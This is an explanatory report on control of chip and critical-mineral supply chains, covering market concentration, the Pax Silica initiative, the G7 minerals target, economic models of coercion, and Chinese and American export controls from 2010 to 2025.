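If one supplier has 99 per cent of a market and another has 1 per cent, the index is 99² + 1² = 9,802. Five equal suppliers give 5 × 20² = 2,000. A monopoly scores 10,000, the maximum. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal suppliers that would produce the same score, which is 1.02 for the near-monopoly. American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated above 1,800, which includes a market with five equal suppliers.

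Gallium is the 99-and-1 case. China's share alone contributes 9,801, and whoever makes the rest can add no more than 1.

The market researcher TrendForce put TSMC's share of contract chipmaking revenue at 71 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, Samsung's at 6.8 and SMIC's at 5.1. The squares of these shares are 5,041, 46 and 26, and the smaller companies add a few dozen more. The total is about 5,150, which makes the market about as concentrated as one with two equal suppliers. But this covers all contract chipmaking, including cheap chips for washing machines. For the most advanced chips, TSMC's share is about 90 per cent, so the total is at least 8,100.

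The index also depends on whether one counts companies or countries. Suppose five Chinese refiners of equal size made all of China's gallium. Each would have 19.8 per cent of the world market, and the index would be about 1,961. A competition lawyer would see a market much like the one with five equal suppliers. A buyer worried about an export ban should count countries, because one order from Beijing would stop exports from all five refiners. The index by country is still 9,802.

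The concentration index rises further when companies are grouped by bloc. Counterpoint, another market researcher, put SK Hynix at 62 per cent of high-bandwidth memory shipments in the second quarter of 2025, Micron at 21 per cent and Samsung at 17 per cent. The index for those shares is 4,574. It rises to 6,682 when the companies are grouped by home country, because SK Hynix and Samsung are both South Korean, and it would be 10,000 if South Korea and the United States acted together.

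The index leaves out how long a replacement would take. Gallium and EUV machines have nearly the same score, but a government with a few hundred million dollars could probably have a gallium plant running within a few years. ASML is still the only company that sells EUV machines, about 25 years after its first prototype.

### Who can hurt whom

The United States and its partners make most of the tools and design and fabricate most of the chips, while China does much of the mineral refining, so each side can hurt the other. If China stopped all exports of rare-earth magnets, the companies that build motors for chipmaking tools would run short, and machines for new fabs in Arizona or Japan would be delayed. If the Netherlands, Japan and the United States stopped selling tools to Chinese fabs and repairing the ones they have, those fabs could not expand as planned and would slowly lose capacity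 as parts wore out.

Losing Chinese magnets would probably do damage sooner than losing access to new chipmaking tools. Some carmakers slowed or halted production within months of China's magnet restrictions in 2025, whereas a fab that can't get new tools can keep using its old ones for years. China's leverage works faster, but its customers can also escape it sooner, at least for metals they need in relatively small amounts.

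The stages on the American side are spread across several countries. American companies lead in design software, chip design and many process tools, but EUV machines come from the Netherlands, leading-edge processors mostly from Taiwan and most high-bandwidth memory from South Korea. Washington can legally restrict what foreign companies do with American technology, but it cannot order TSMC to build a fab as Beijing can order SMIC. These governments have to agree before they can act as one bloc, and Pax Silica is the American attempt to secure that agreement.

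### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025. Seven countries signed its founding declaration: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline from a Washington think tank, counts 25 signatories by August 2026.

Washington appears to have picked several Pax Silica members for what they produce. CEPA's *Pax Silica* notes that most early signatories host an important chokepoint, such as Japan's chemicals and optics or Australia's minerals, but finds the criteria for joining unclear. Qatar, a major helium producer, and the United Arab Emirates joined early in 2026, followed by India. IANS's *US Launches Pax Silica AI Partnership for Tech Supply Chains* (2026) reports that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and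 the European Union joined at a summit in Washington in June. ASML is based in the Netherlands, and Germany and Kazakhstan both have idle gallium plants.

In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean counts 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan, one more than ITIF's total, perhaps because of Taiwan's unusual diplomatic status. He also reports criticism that the membership is inconsistent because it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico.

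The founding text, the *Pax Silica Declaration*, is about a page long. The signatories "recognize" that reliable supply chains matter, "encourage" joint work on everything from software to minerals refining, and "intend" to strengthen cooperation. They want fewer "excessive dependencies" and object to overcapacity and dumping, but do not name China. Their most concrete promise is that they "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. No signatory commits to selling a given quantity, sharing stocks in a shortage or ending sales to a rival. Thirty-five countries have also signed a separate statement on AI opportunity, covering access to AI and its use.

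Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state who runs the initiative, called it "an action platform, not another international bureaucracy". By that standard the money is thin. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) traced what Washington had announced:

- In March the State Department said that it intended to put $250m of foreign assistance into a Pax Silica Fund for minerals, factories and chip supply chains. The outlet's reporters could not establish how much of this Congress had appropriated or the department had spent.
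- In August the department invited bids for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, with up to $50m available. The public listing gave the programme's total funding as $0. By 17 November the reporters had not been able to confirm that anyone had won an award.

Even if all $250m arrives, it would buy roughly one EUV machine. The department hopes private and sovereign investors will add far more, and Bean names SoftBank of Japan, Temasek of Singapore and Mubadala of the United Arab Emirates as proposed backers. After the June summit, Bean found few tangible results and urged the administration to announce specific mineral purchase agreements and investments by the initiative's first anniversary, in December 2026.

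The largest physical project is a planned industrial zone at New Clark City in the Philippines, about the size of 3,000 football fields. Bean expects it to help with packaging and mineral processing, two stages where the American-led group needs more capacity. By official estimates, it would use up to 90 million litres of water a day. More than 70 organisations have joined a network against it, and activists say it would displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people. Maxwell reports that tens of thousands of Filipinos were protesting in November while the allied governments signed their next declaration in California.

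That text, the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity, dates from 15 November 2026. Its signatories were Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) gives the fullest account of the two categories they agreed to protect. The first is sensitive technologies, including materials and manufacturing know-how, whose theft or hostile purchase could give someone a military advantage or "undue economic leverage". The second is critical infrastructure, such as ports, energy networks and data systems.

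The ten governments also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply-chain cooperation, secure industrial hubs, and security and resilience. Progress has been slow, since Helberg had promised working groups early in the year, in remarks included in the Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica*.

Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) notes that the declaration on protecting AI supply chains creates no tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. Each government decides later what, if anything, to do. A signatory that kept selling sensitive tools to China, or kept its helium for itself in a shortage, might annoy Washington but would break no commitment in the text. The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to ASML and TSMC, were not among the ten original signatories. Maxwell cites a Bloomberg report that the Netherlands, Germany and Sweden were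 expected to sign within days.

The Chinese foreign ministry replied that AI is a common asset of humanity and that nobody should form exclusive blocs around it. An editorial in Science and Technology Daily added that the pact would raise costs and lengthen development times. It also quoted *Pax Silica*, a January analysis by the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, which described the pact as "still without an implementation mechanism". The newspaper has an obvious interest in belittling the pact, but the American critics agree that it has no such mechanism yet.

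Elcano also argues that Washington no longer considers it essential to slow its competitors and wants above all to stay ahead at the frontier. In December 2025, the month of Pax Silica's launch, Washington approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip, by then no longer the company's best, to selected Chinese customers. On this reading, Pax Silica is mainly a way to keep the owners of bottlenecks on the American side.

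### The G7's minerals pledge

Pax Silica covers the whole chain loosely. The G7, a group of seven large industrial democracies, has set a narrower, numerical goal. According to Washington Examiner's *G7 leaders agree to plan to undo China’s dominance in critical minerals* (2026), the leaders agreed at their June 2026 summit in France that by 2030 no single country outside the group and its partners should supply more than 60 per cent of rare earths and permanent magnets. They hope to reach 50 per cent as soon as possible. Presumably the limit applies to what the members buy.

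On the concentration index, a supplier with 90 per cent of the market contributes 8,100 points, one with 60 per cent contributes 3,600 and one with 50 per cent contributes 2,500. Meeting the target would therefore reduce concentration substantially but still leave the market highly concentrated. A Chinese embargo would then remove up to three-fifths of the members' supply instead of nearly all of it. Losing three-fifths of a cheap input that factories cannot do without would still be severe, but the remaining supply could keep the most valuable users going.

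The G7 leaders also declared that they "stand ready to take actions, where necessary in a coordinated manner, against economic coercion" (G7, 2026), but they did not specify the actions or what would trigger them. The practical measures include coordinated stockpiling (E&E News, *G7 leaders roll out plan to cut reliance on China for minerals*) and a platform for sharing data and responding to crises, with the IEA monitoring markets. News Times' *G-7 sets up critical minerals alliance and crisis platform* (2026) reports that the first pilots will cover lithium and nickel. These are mainly battery metals, so the pilots will do little for chipmakers.

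### Could either side hold the whole chain by 2030?

Whether any bloc controls the whole chain depends largely on what "control" means. It could mean having every stage at the frontier, with enough output for the bloc to supply itself at a bearable cost. It could also mean having a complete chain that works but produces fewer and worse chips.

The American-led group starts much closer to a complete frontier chain because it already has the stages that are hardest to copy. Its main gap is refining, which is established chemistry and, for gallium and some other metals, involves tiny quantities. Its members can also afford to pay double the Chinese price for these materials, which are a trivial part of a chip's cost.

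Rare earths are the main obstacle because, by the IEA's figures, the planned metal and magnet plants outside China could use less than half of what the announced mines would produce. Companies would have to add plants much faster than they have announced them, and run them at higher cost than their Chinese competitors. It is also doubtful that the group would hold together, since its members have signed nothing that obliges them to supply one another. Even a friendly supplier can fail to deliver. Qatar was a Pax Silica member when the war with Iran cut off its helium.

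China has the opposite advantages: refineries, a huge domestic market for chips, and a single government that can make its fabs buy local tools even when foreign ones are better. SMIC got further without EUV than many Western analysts had expected. If the Shenzhen prototype produces working chips by 2028, China will have a domestic supplier at every stage of the chain.

But going from a working chip made on a prototype machine to mass production can take many years. ASML had an EUV prototype in 2001, and the first commercial chips made with its EUV machines came out around 2019. Chinese engineers know that the method works and can study ASML's solutions, so they should need much less time, though probably more than the two years between 2028 and 2030. China would also have to catch up in memory and inspection tools over the same period, while TSMC, which began mass production of a still finer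 process in late 2025, keeps advancing.

Neither side is likely to hold the full frontier chain by about 2030. The American-led group has the better chance, and with stockpiles it could plausibly make a Chinese embargo expensive but bearable for chipmakers, even if carmakers and weapons makers still suffered. China is more likely to have a complete but inferior chain than a frontier one. Its chips would be several years behind TSMC's and costly to make, but no foreign government could shut down any stage of the chain. AI that did much of the engineering could shorten both timetables, but companies would still have to build the refineries and fabs, and customers would still have to certify their output.

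## When does control of an input give power over others?

China has 99 per cent of the gallium market, and ASML has 100 per cent of the market for EUV machines. Such a share gives a government power over a buyer only if the buyer would rather do what the government asks than go without the product. That depends on what the buyer can get elsewhere, how soon, and how much it would lose by complying.

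The economist Albert Hirschman set out the basic theory in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945). He was thinking of how Germany had used trade to gain leverage over its neighbours before the war. As Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger explain in *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (2026), Hirschman rejected the idea that trade must be politically harmless because both sides gain from it. Both can gain, but one may have far more to lose if the trade stops. Suppose the bloc buys 60 per cent of Orvia's exports, which make up 0.3 per cent of the bloc's imports. Without that trade, Orvia has a depression and the bloc has to look for other suppliers. Orvia stands to lose even more if the bloc has been giving it good terms.

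Adam Smith expected free trade to run through many small channels, none important enough to worry about. Hirschman was less confident. To measure how heavily a country's trade depended on a few partners, he devised an early version of the previous section's concentration index. He wanted governments to hand some economic sovereignty to an international institution. Clayton and colleagues recount that economists then mostly ignored the subject for decades and left it to political scientists.

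### The most a target will give up

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger have turned Hirschman's idea into a formal model, which they present in *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (2026). They use the word hegemon for a state, such as the United States or China, that can coordinate threats across many commercial relationships. The hegemon tells a foreign company or government to do something costly, such as paying more or dropping a rival's technology, and threatens to withhold its inputs otherwise. The target complies if

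V(in) − c ≥ V(out)

where V(in) is what the target earns with the inputs, c is the cost of complying, and V(out) is its outside option, what it earns without them. Economists call this condition the participation constraint. The costliest demand the target will accept is V(in) − V(out), and the authors treat that gap as the hegemon's power.

Suppose Orvian industries earn $100m a year using the bloc's chips and would earn $70m with the best chips available elsewhere. The bloc can demand anything that costs Orvia up to $30m a year, such as higher chip prices, cheaper gallium or a vote at the United Nations. Orvia should refuse a demand that would cost it $35m a year.

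The bloc wants this gap to be wide. Orvia cares about its outside option because a bloc that bargains hard will leave it with little more than that. In *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), target countries therefore subsidise inferior domestic products. The paper's hegemon can gain by binding itself not to coerce them, but it may also subsidise its own exports to keep them dependent, so cheap exports are weak evidence of good intentions.

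The paper describes compliance as voluntary, meaning only that the target prefers it to the punishment. A threat can be coercive even when giving in is the sensible choice.

### Joint threats

A hegemon can also announce that if a buyer cheats one supplier in its bloc, all of them will stop selling to that buyer. In the basic model, buyers receive goods before they pay, and the prospect of losing the supplier permanently deters them from defaulting. Losing every supplier in the bloc is a stronger deterrent, so each supplier can safely deliver more before being paid.

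This can make both sides better off. The paper's example is China's Belt and Road Initiative, which lends to developing countries and ties the loans to trade. Courts can't easily make a government repay, but a government that would also lose its trade with China if it defaulted has a stronger reason to repay, so it can borrow more. China can ask for political concessions in return.

Joint threats are especially strong when the goods can replace each other. If the bloc stops selling chips to Orvia, Orvian companies can rent computing power from the bloc's cloud providers and lose perhaps $10m. If it cuts off only the cloud services, they can buy more chips and again lose about $10m. Losing both might cost them $60m.

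### Why companies can be easier to coerce than governments

If Washington wants to stop sales of lithography machines to China, it can pressure ASML or the Dutch government. *The Targets of Geoeconomic Coercion* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) uses this example to introduce a model of which target a hegemon should choose.

Suppose 100 small Orvian phone companies use network equipment from the bloc's rival. Each earns $6m a year from it, but would earn only $1.5m if the others stopped using it, because the equipment is worth less when few companies have it. Each also earns $2m a year from the bloc's chips. The bloc tells every company to drop the equipment or lose the chips. A company that expects the others to obey will obey too, because it would earn $2m from the chips and only $1.5m from the equipment. If all 100 obey, together they give up $600m a year from the equipment to keep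 $200m from the chips.

A government deciding for all 100 companies would compare the totals and refuse. A single company would also refuse if it were sure the others would, so the bloc has to convince each one that resistance would fail.

Pressing the government has a different advantage. Orvian banks may earn $500m from the bloc's chips without using the rival's equipment. Threatening the banks doesn't affect the phone companies, but the government stands to lose $700m in total, and it can order the phone companies to give up their $600m. The paper concludes that a hegemon should target companies when these knock-on effects between them are large, and the government when most of its leverage is over an industry other than the one it wants to change. This relies on the generous assumption that the government can give its companies any order it likes. The argument about companies also fits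 Huawei's telecoms equipment much better than ASML, which is one large company without many small competitors.

### What losing a supplier costs

The size of the gap depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution, written σ, which measures how easily buyers can replace one source with another. If one source becomes 1 per cent dearer relative to the rest, buyers reduce their relative purchases from it by about σ per cent. Economists often assume that σ is the same at every price. If it is also above 1, then losing a supplier that had a share s of the buyer's spending multiplies the input's price index (the cost of a unit of the best available mix) by

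(1 − s)^(−1/(σ − 1))

The formula follows from how the index is built. The index raised to the power 1 − σ is a sum with one term for each supplier, and each term's fraction of the sum equals that supplier's share of spending. Removing a supplier with share s leaves 1 − s of the sum, and raising that to the power 1/(1 − σ) gives the formula.

| Share of spending lost | σ = 1.5 | σ = 3 | σ = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
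| 50% | 4 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 85% | 44 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| 95% | 400 | 4.5 | 1.8 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 10 | 2.5 |

The effect grows much faster as the hegemon's market share nears 100 per cent. At σ = 3, the price its target would face after a cut-off rises by 12 per cent when the hegemon's share goes from 50 to 60 per cent, and by 73 per cent when it goes from 85 to 95 per cent. The G7's target for rare earths looks more valuable on this measure than on the concentration index. At the same σ, reducing China's share from 90 to 60 per cent would halve the multiplier, from 3.2 to 1.6.

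Coalitions benefit from the same effect. If two allies each have 45 per cent of a market and σ is 3, either one acting alone can raise the target's price by 35 per cent, but together they can more than triple it. The coalition therefore loses most of its power over the price if one ally defects.

Clayton and colleagues write the same formula as (1/(1 − ω))^(1/(σ − 1)), where ω is the hegemon's share, but they apply it only to the imported part of an input. Their full measure of power also counts home producers and how much the target spends on the input. Their elasticities for goods are 6 between foreign sources and 3 between home and foreign ones. With these values, losing 85 per cent of imports raises the input's overall price by 9 per cent in a country where home producers supply 70 per cent of what is used, and by 46 per cent in a country that imports everything. Losing 95 per cent of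 imports raises it by 12 per cent in the first country and 82 per cent in the second.

### When there is no substitute

As σ falls towards 1, the multiplier goes to infinity. When σ is 1 or less, production needs every source, so even a supplier with 1 per cent of the market could stop production.

That describes different materials well, but not rival sellers of the same metal. A fab can replace Qatari helium with American helium once it has certified the new supplier, but it cannot replace helium with extra tungsten. The elasticity of substitution between sources may be high even when the elasticity between materials is close to zero.

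For cheap inputs, only a stoppage gives much leverage. At σ = 3, losing 95 per cent of supply would raise the cost of the gas in the earlier wafer example from $10 to $45, and the fab would make no serious concession to save $35. To threaten the whole $10,000 sale, a bloc has to block even the last few per cent of supply, which is much harder than having a large market share.

The formula can also understate the harm because it assumes each target is too small to affect world prices. If Orvia alone lost access to Chinese gallium, the few other producers could supply it at close to the old price. If every Pax Silica member lost access at once, they would all bid for the remaining 1 per cent.

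Substitution gets easier with time, as buyers certify new suppliers, engineers redesign products and investors build plants. If σ rose from 1.5 to 3 and then to 6, the multiplier for a 95 per cent loss would fall from 400 to 4.5 and then to 1.8. A bloc that wants a lasting concession therefore has a bargaining advantage that shrinks over time. The paper's estimates are for the medium run and exclude the first chaotic weeks.

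### Where American and Chinese power lies

Using data for 2019, Clayton and colleagues find that finance is an important source of American power, while nearly all Chinese power comes from goods. Their elasticity for financial services is only 1.78, so losing 85 per cent of foreign supply multiplies the price by 11, whereas the same loss multiplies the price of goods by 1.5. The American-led coalition, which in their calculations includes the euro area, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, often provides over 80 or 90 per cent of a country's imported financial services.

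Judging by the paper's charts, the most exposed countries would lose very roughly 15 per cent of business profits if the United States alone cut them off, 8 per cent if China did, and a third if the whole American-led coalition did. Profits are about a fifth of national income in the paper's model, so the losses would be perhaps 3, 2 and 7 per cent of national income respectively.

These estimates are of limited use for chips and minerals. They group all goods and non-financial services into one category, which the paper acknowledges can hide Chinese control of rare earths. They also leave out Chinese parts inside goods that other countries export.

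The estimates are more informative about how targets escape. The 2024 version of *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* estimates that the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved between 2014 and 2021, as Russia prepared for more sanctions. It argues that most of the loss of American financial power would come as an alternative grew from 1 to 10 per cent of the market, and that the next 40 points would matter less. Under the formula for imports, the first nine points account for a modest majority of the combined fall, 59 per cent when power is measured in logarithms, as it is in the paper.

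### Two rival hegemons

*The Great Game* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) adds a second hegemon. Each hegemon sells the other an upstream product, such as chips, and uses chips from both countries to make a downstream product, such as AI services, for the rest of the world. Countries that can use only one hegemon's AI are its allies, and those that can use both are boundary countries.

Selling chips to China earns American chipmakers money but makes Chinese AI cheaper, which gives boundary countries a better alternative if they refuse an American demand. Containment means restricting chip sales to the rival and pressing other countries to avoid its AI. A hegemon leans towards containment when the two AI products are close substitutes and its own is especially valuable to boundary countries. If the products serve different purposes, the hegemon gains more from accommodation, which means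 selling the rival chips at a profit. It may even encourage boundary countries to buy the rival's AI, because that increases demand for the hegemon's chips.

Suppose a boundary country earns 100 with both products, 80 with only the Chinese one and 85 with only the American one. Ignoring demands about what it buys, the United States can extract 20 and China 15, so the country keeps 65. If either product alone would give it 98, each hegemon can extract only 2 and it keeps 96. If either alone would give it 50, each can extract 50 and it keeps nothing.

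A boundary country does best when the two hegemons' products are similar, which is also when the hegemons have most reason to contain each other. Their demands on the country then partly cancel out, though chip restrictions that make one side's AI more expensive can still hurt the boundary country. In the model, allies have an outside option of zero, so a patron can take everything they gain from its technology. Real allies have more choice, but a country that depends entirely on one side's technology does bargain from a weaker position. Boundary countries would start to resemble allies if one bloc's AI pulled far ahead.

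### Fishman's three tests

Governments cannot estimate elasticities for every input they buy. In *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026), Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, gives three rougher tests for a chokepoint.

Control of an input gives power over others only if a single country, or a coalition of close allies, has a near monopoly on it. China has one in rare-earth refining, and the United States has one through the dollar, which is on one side of nearly 90 per cent of currency trades. The United States has no such hold as a consumer market, because it buys only about 13 per cent of the world's imports. Brazil and China both sold less to it in 2025, after it raised tariffs, but still exported record amounts overall.

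Control of an input gives power only if buyers also lack a short-term substitute. In January 2020 the United States imported about three-quarters of its medical masks from China, and shortages followed when Beijing kept them for its own people. American factories quadrupled their output of N95 masks within a year, so masks were not a chokepoint. A typical rare-earth mine, by contrast, takes nine years to start producing. CSIS's *Economic Warfare and Military Power* distinguishes whether the target can replace the input from how quickly and cheaply it can adjust.

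Finally, the controlling country must be able to do far more harm than it suffers. Canada sends over 75 per cent of its exports to the United States, but one economist estimated that a 25 per cent tariff on them would cost American households about $700 each. Washington exempted most Canadian goods. China earned about $3.4bn from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. Fishman cites a USGS estimate that losing 30 per cent of the supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cost the American economy over $600bn. That estimate calls for the same caution as the agency's similar one for gallium, but even if it were ten times too high, the American loss would far exceed China's export earnings.

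The model of Clayton and colleagues largely leaves out this last test, because their hegemon loses nothing by punishing a tiny country. That is reasonable for Orvia but not for Canada.

Gallium easily passes the first and third tests, and passes the second for a few years. American helium fails the first, even with Qatar's plants out of action. In the Goldman Sachs interview *Edward Fishman on Economic Chokepoints* (2026), Fishman adds that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the work humans do, could become another case if one laboratory develops it first. By his second test, that laboratory's power would depend on how long competitors took to catch up.

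A supplier that passes all three tests may only want more money. In *What exactly is the panic in Critical Minerals about?*, Parsons, de Vanssay and Zhang (2026) argue that commentators substantially overstate China's "weaponization" of minerals and that its policies are what one would expect from a near-monopolist trying to capture surplus. The terms of sale are one way to distinguish profit-seeking from coercion. A profit-seeking monopolist should sell to anyone who pays enough, while a government bent on coercion will refuse particular buyers or ask for something other than money.

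### What the model leaves out

The formula compares a buyer that has the input with one that has lost it, so it leaves out stockpiles. A stockpile only has to last until σ has risen. For example, a fab with eight months of gas in storage may need only six months to certify another supplier.

Smuggling also weakens a ban. If a hegemon has 95 per cent of the market and a tenth of its sales still reach the target at the old price, the ban has the same effect as a fully enforced ban by a supplier with 85.5 per cent. At σ = 3, the multiplier falls from 4.5 to 2.6. Fishman told Goldman Sachs that chip controls are harder to enforce than financial sanctions because chips pass through many intermediaries and resellers. He also said that no technology company had yet faced anything like the $9bn fine that the bank BNP Paribas received for breaking sanctions.

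The players in the model have full information, so the hegemon never asks for too much and the target never refuses a demand it should have accepted. By contrast, American officials probably misread Iran before the 2026 war, according to Fishman. Analysts had assumed that closing the Strait of Hormuz would take scores of mines and block Iran's own oil exports. Instead, Iran hit a few ships with cheap drones and missiles, which frightened other shippers away while tankers carrying Iranian oil kept sailing.

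Clayton and colleagues deliberately leave out military force, which is the most important omission for a dominant bloc. If the bloc can only withhold chips, Orvia can refuse its demands and still earn $70m, so the bloc can make demands that cost Orvia at most $30m. If the bloc can also occupy the refinery and leave Orvia with $40m, that limit rises to $60m.

A government may also prefer force even when it has economic leverage. To stop Venezuela's oil exports, Washington could have threatened sanctions on the Chinese banks and refineries that handled the oil, but it sent the navy instead. In the interview with Goldman Sachs, Fishman interprets this to mean that the administration was more willing to risk military escalation than an economic fight with Beijing.

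## How have China and the United States used their export controls?

China and the United States have each restricted the other's access to important inputs since 2022, and China may have done the same to Japan in 2010. This section describes what the restricting government demanded in each episode, what the target conceded, how the target tried to escape the restrictions, and where the episode falls on the ladder from open purchase to conquest.

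### Japan and the rare earths of 2010

On 7 September 2010 a Chinese trawler collided with Japanese coast guard ships near islands that both countries claim. Japan arrested the captain, and China demanded his release. About two weeks later, the New York Times reported that China had stopped shipping rare earths to Japan, which bought about 90 per cent of its supply from China. Japanese prosecutors freed the captain on 24 September, citing relations with China as one reason.

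It is unclear whether China imposed an embargo in this case, which commentators treat as the classic example of mineral coercion. Beijing denied it and never published an order, but 31 Japanese companies told their government that shipments had been held up, and deliveries did not return to normal until November. The political scientist Alastair Iain Johnston later examined Japanese port records and found no uniform fall in imports after the arrest. Perhaps some Chinese officials held back some cargoes, with or without instructions from their superiors.

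Even a deliberate stoppage of rare earth exports would probably explain little of what Japan conceded. News of the stoppage broke only a day or two before Japan released the captain, too soon for factories to run short. China had also cancelled ministerial contacts and detained four Japanese construction employees. After the release, China demanded an apology and compensation, and Japan refused both even though rare earths were still arriving late. If Beijing ordered the stoppage, it was an embargo meant to extract a concession, the fifth rung of the ladder.

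The main cause of the price spike was a cut China had made to its rare-earth export quota in July 2010, two months before the collision. The quota for the second half of the year was 72 per cent below that of a year earlier. China said it wanted to conserve the resource and reduce pollution from mining. Critics saw the quota as industrial policy because it made rare earths more expensive for foreign manufacturers than for Chinese ones. Outside China, the price of neodymium oxide, a magnet material, rose roughly tenfold between early 2010 and mid-2011. It had lost most of that gain by the end of 2012.

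The political scientist Eugene Gholz found that exporters in China got around the quotas by smuggling rare earths out, or by mixing them with a little of another metal so that the quota no longer applied. Japan's approach took longer. A state agency and the trading house Sojitz put $250m into Lynas, an Australian mining company, and manufacturers learned to use less of the metals. China abolished the quotas in 2015, after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

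Japan's dependence on China for rare earths fell from about 90 per cent to about 60 per cent in roughly a decade. The G7 now wants to cut its dependence to 60 per cent by 2030, which looks ambitious by comparison. The Japanese average also does not show the gap in heavier rare earths, such as dysprosium, which Lynas did not start producing until 2025.

More recently, China has put pressure on Japan openly. In February 2026 its commerce ministry put 20 Japanese organisations, including the carmaker Subaru, on a watch list for dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. In June the ministry urged Japanese businesses to press their government to correct its "mistakes", after Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi's remarks about Taiwan.

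### From gallium licences to a ban

China began to require export licences for gallium and germanium on 1 August 2023. Chinese customs recorded no exports of either metal that month, and shipments then resumed at a lower level. The controls amounted to a threat to withhold trade, but one that Beijing could deny, because it cited national security, named no target and made no demand. The Netherlands had announced licence requirements for exports of lithography machines only days before China announced its controls, and a former Chinese vice-minister of commerce, Wei Jianguo, said that more measures would follow if the restrictions on Chinese technology continued.

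China announced controls on graphite in October 2023, three days after Washington tightened its chip rules, and on antimony, a metal used in ammunition and flame retardants, in 2024. On 3 December 2024, the day after another package of American controls, it issued Announcement 46. The first clause bans dual-use exports to American military users. Under the second, according to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), China would in principle refuse to export gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the United States, and would check graphite buyers more strictly. Anyone in any country who passed such goods on to American buyers would also break Chinese law.

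If Beijing hoped to make Washington relax its chip controls, it had no success for two years, and Washington tightened them further. The ban was a full embargo on paper, but in practice it worked more like a tax, because American buyers could still get the banned minerals at a higher price. Reuters found that the United States imported 3,834 tons of antimony oxides from Thailand and Mexico between December 2024 and April 2025, almost as much as in the previous three years combined. Gallium imports also rose. The European price of antimony had more than tripled during 2024.

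### The licences of April 2025

On 4 April 2025, two days after President Trump announced steep tariffs on most of the world, China required export licences for seven rare earths and the magnets that contain them. This time the rule covered buyers in every country, so there were far fewer places from which goods could be rerouted. China's magnet exports fell to 1,238 tons in May, 74 per cent less than a year earlier, and the European price of dysprosium roughly tripled within weeks. According to *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen* (Ganglani, 2026), the shortages threatened factory production in both the United States and Europe.

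Export licences can do more than a ban because they also give officials information about buyers. On a podcast from the consultancy Trivium China, Gerard DiPippo of Eurasia Group explained that applicants have to describe their supply chains, so Chinese officials learn who needs what. They can then spot a company that orders more than it uses, either to build a stockpile or to resell to someone on a blacklist. Without stockpiles, any tightening quickly affects foreign factories. In the earlier model's terms, the licence system keeps buyers from improving their outside option.

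Rare earths easily pass Fishman's test of relative harm, since restricting them hurts China very little. A ban on battery exports would hurt Chinese battery makers, whose exports Cory Combs of Trivium China put at more than $60bn a year. DiPippo found about 300 categories of intermediate goods in which China has at least half the world market, but he doubts that restricting any group of them would put as much pressure on other countries with as little harm to China as restricting critical minerals does.

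China wanted the United States to remove its tariffs. By mid-April they had reached 145 per cent on most Chinese goods, and Washington cut them to 30 per cent at talks in Geneva on 12 May. It is hard to say how much China's controls on magnet exports contributed to the cut, because financial markets were also falling and American importers were cancelling orders.

The next round is clearer evidence. Washington complained that China was still slow to issue the licences, and in late May it stopped sales to China of chip design software, jet engine parts and ethane, a raw material for plastics. After talks in London in June, China approved licences faster and Washington lifted its new restrictions. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had said publicly that the United States would lift its measures as the rare earths arrived. By August, Chinese magnet exports were higher than a year earlier.

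Both governments had used the fifth rung, and each made concessions to regain an input it had been buying freely in March. The United States began trying to end its dependence on Chinese rare earths in July, when the Pentagon agreed to invest $400m in MP Materials, which runs the only large American rare-earth mine, and guaranteed it a minimum price nearly twice the market price.

### The rules of October 2025

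The United States keeps a list of foreign companies that need a licence to buy American technology. On 30 September 2025 the Commerce Department published the Affiliates Rule, which extended the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed companies. The rule immediately covered thousands of Chinese subsidiaries.

China answered on 9 October with its widest controls so far. It extended them to five more rare earths, refining equipment, some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad, so that a foreign company would need a Chinese licence to export a listed product if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 per cent of the product's value. Beijing would decide case by case on goods for making logic chips of the 14-nanometre class or finer, or memory chips with 256 or more layers, and on goods for AI research with possible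 military uses. It would generally refuse licences for exports to foreign armed forces.

China took the idea from the United States, which has long claimed control over foreign goods made with American technology. Read literally, the Chinese rule would cover even DiPippo's example of a Chinese battery inside a car that a factory in Poland sells to France. Chinese officials said they wanted to keep rare earths out of foreign weapons, while critics in Washington saw an attempt to gain a veto over the world's chip industry. The text fits either reading. It is not known how China would have traced materials worth a tenth of a per cent of a product's value, because it paused the rule before its main provisions on foreign goods took effect.

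Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff. He and Xi Jinping then agreed to a truce in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. According to Ganglani, Trump lowered tariffs, and in return China agreed to act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl, resume soybean purchases and pause its rare-earth controls. Washington also suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year. This was a real concession, even though the rule was only a month old, because American officials had said for years that security controls were not negotiable. The older American controls on AI chips and tools stayed in place.

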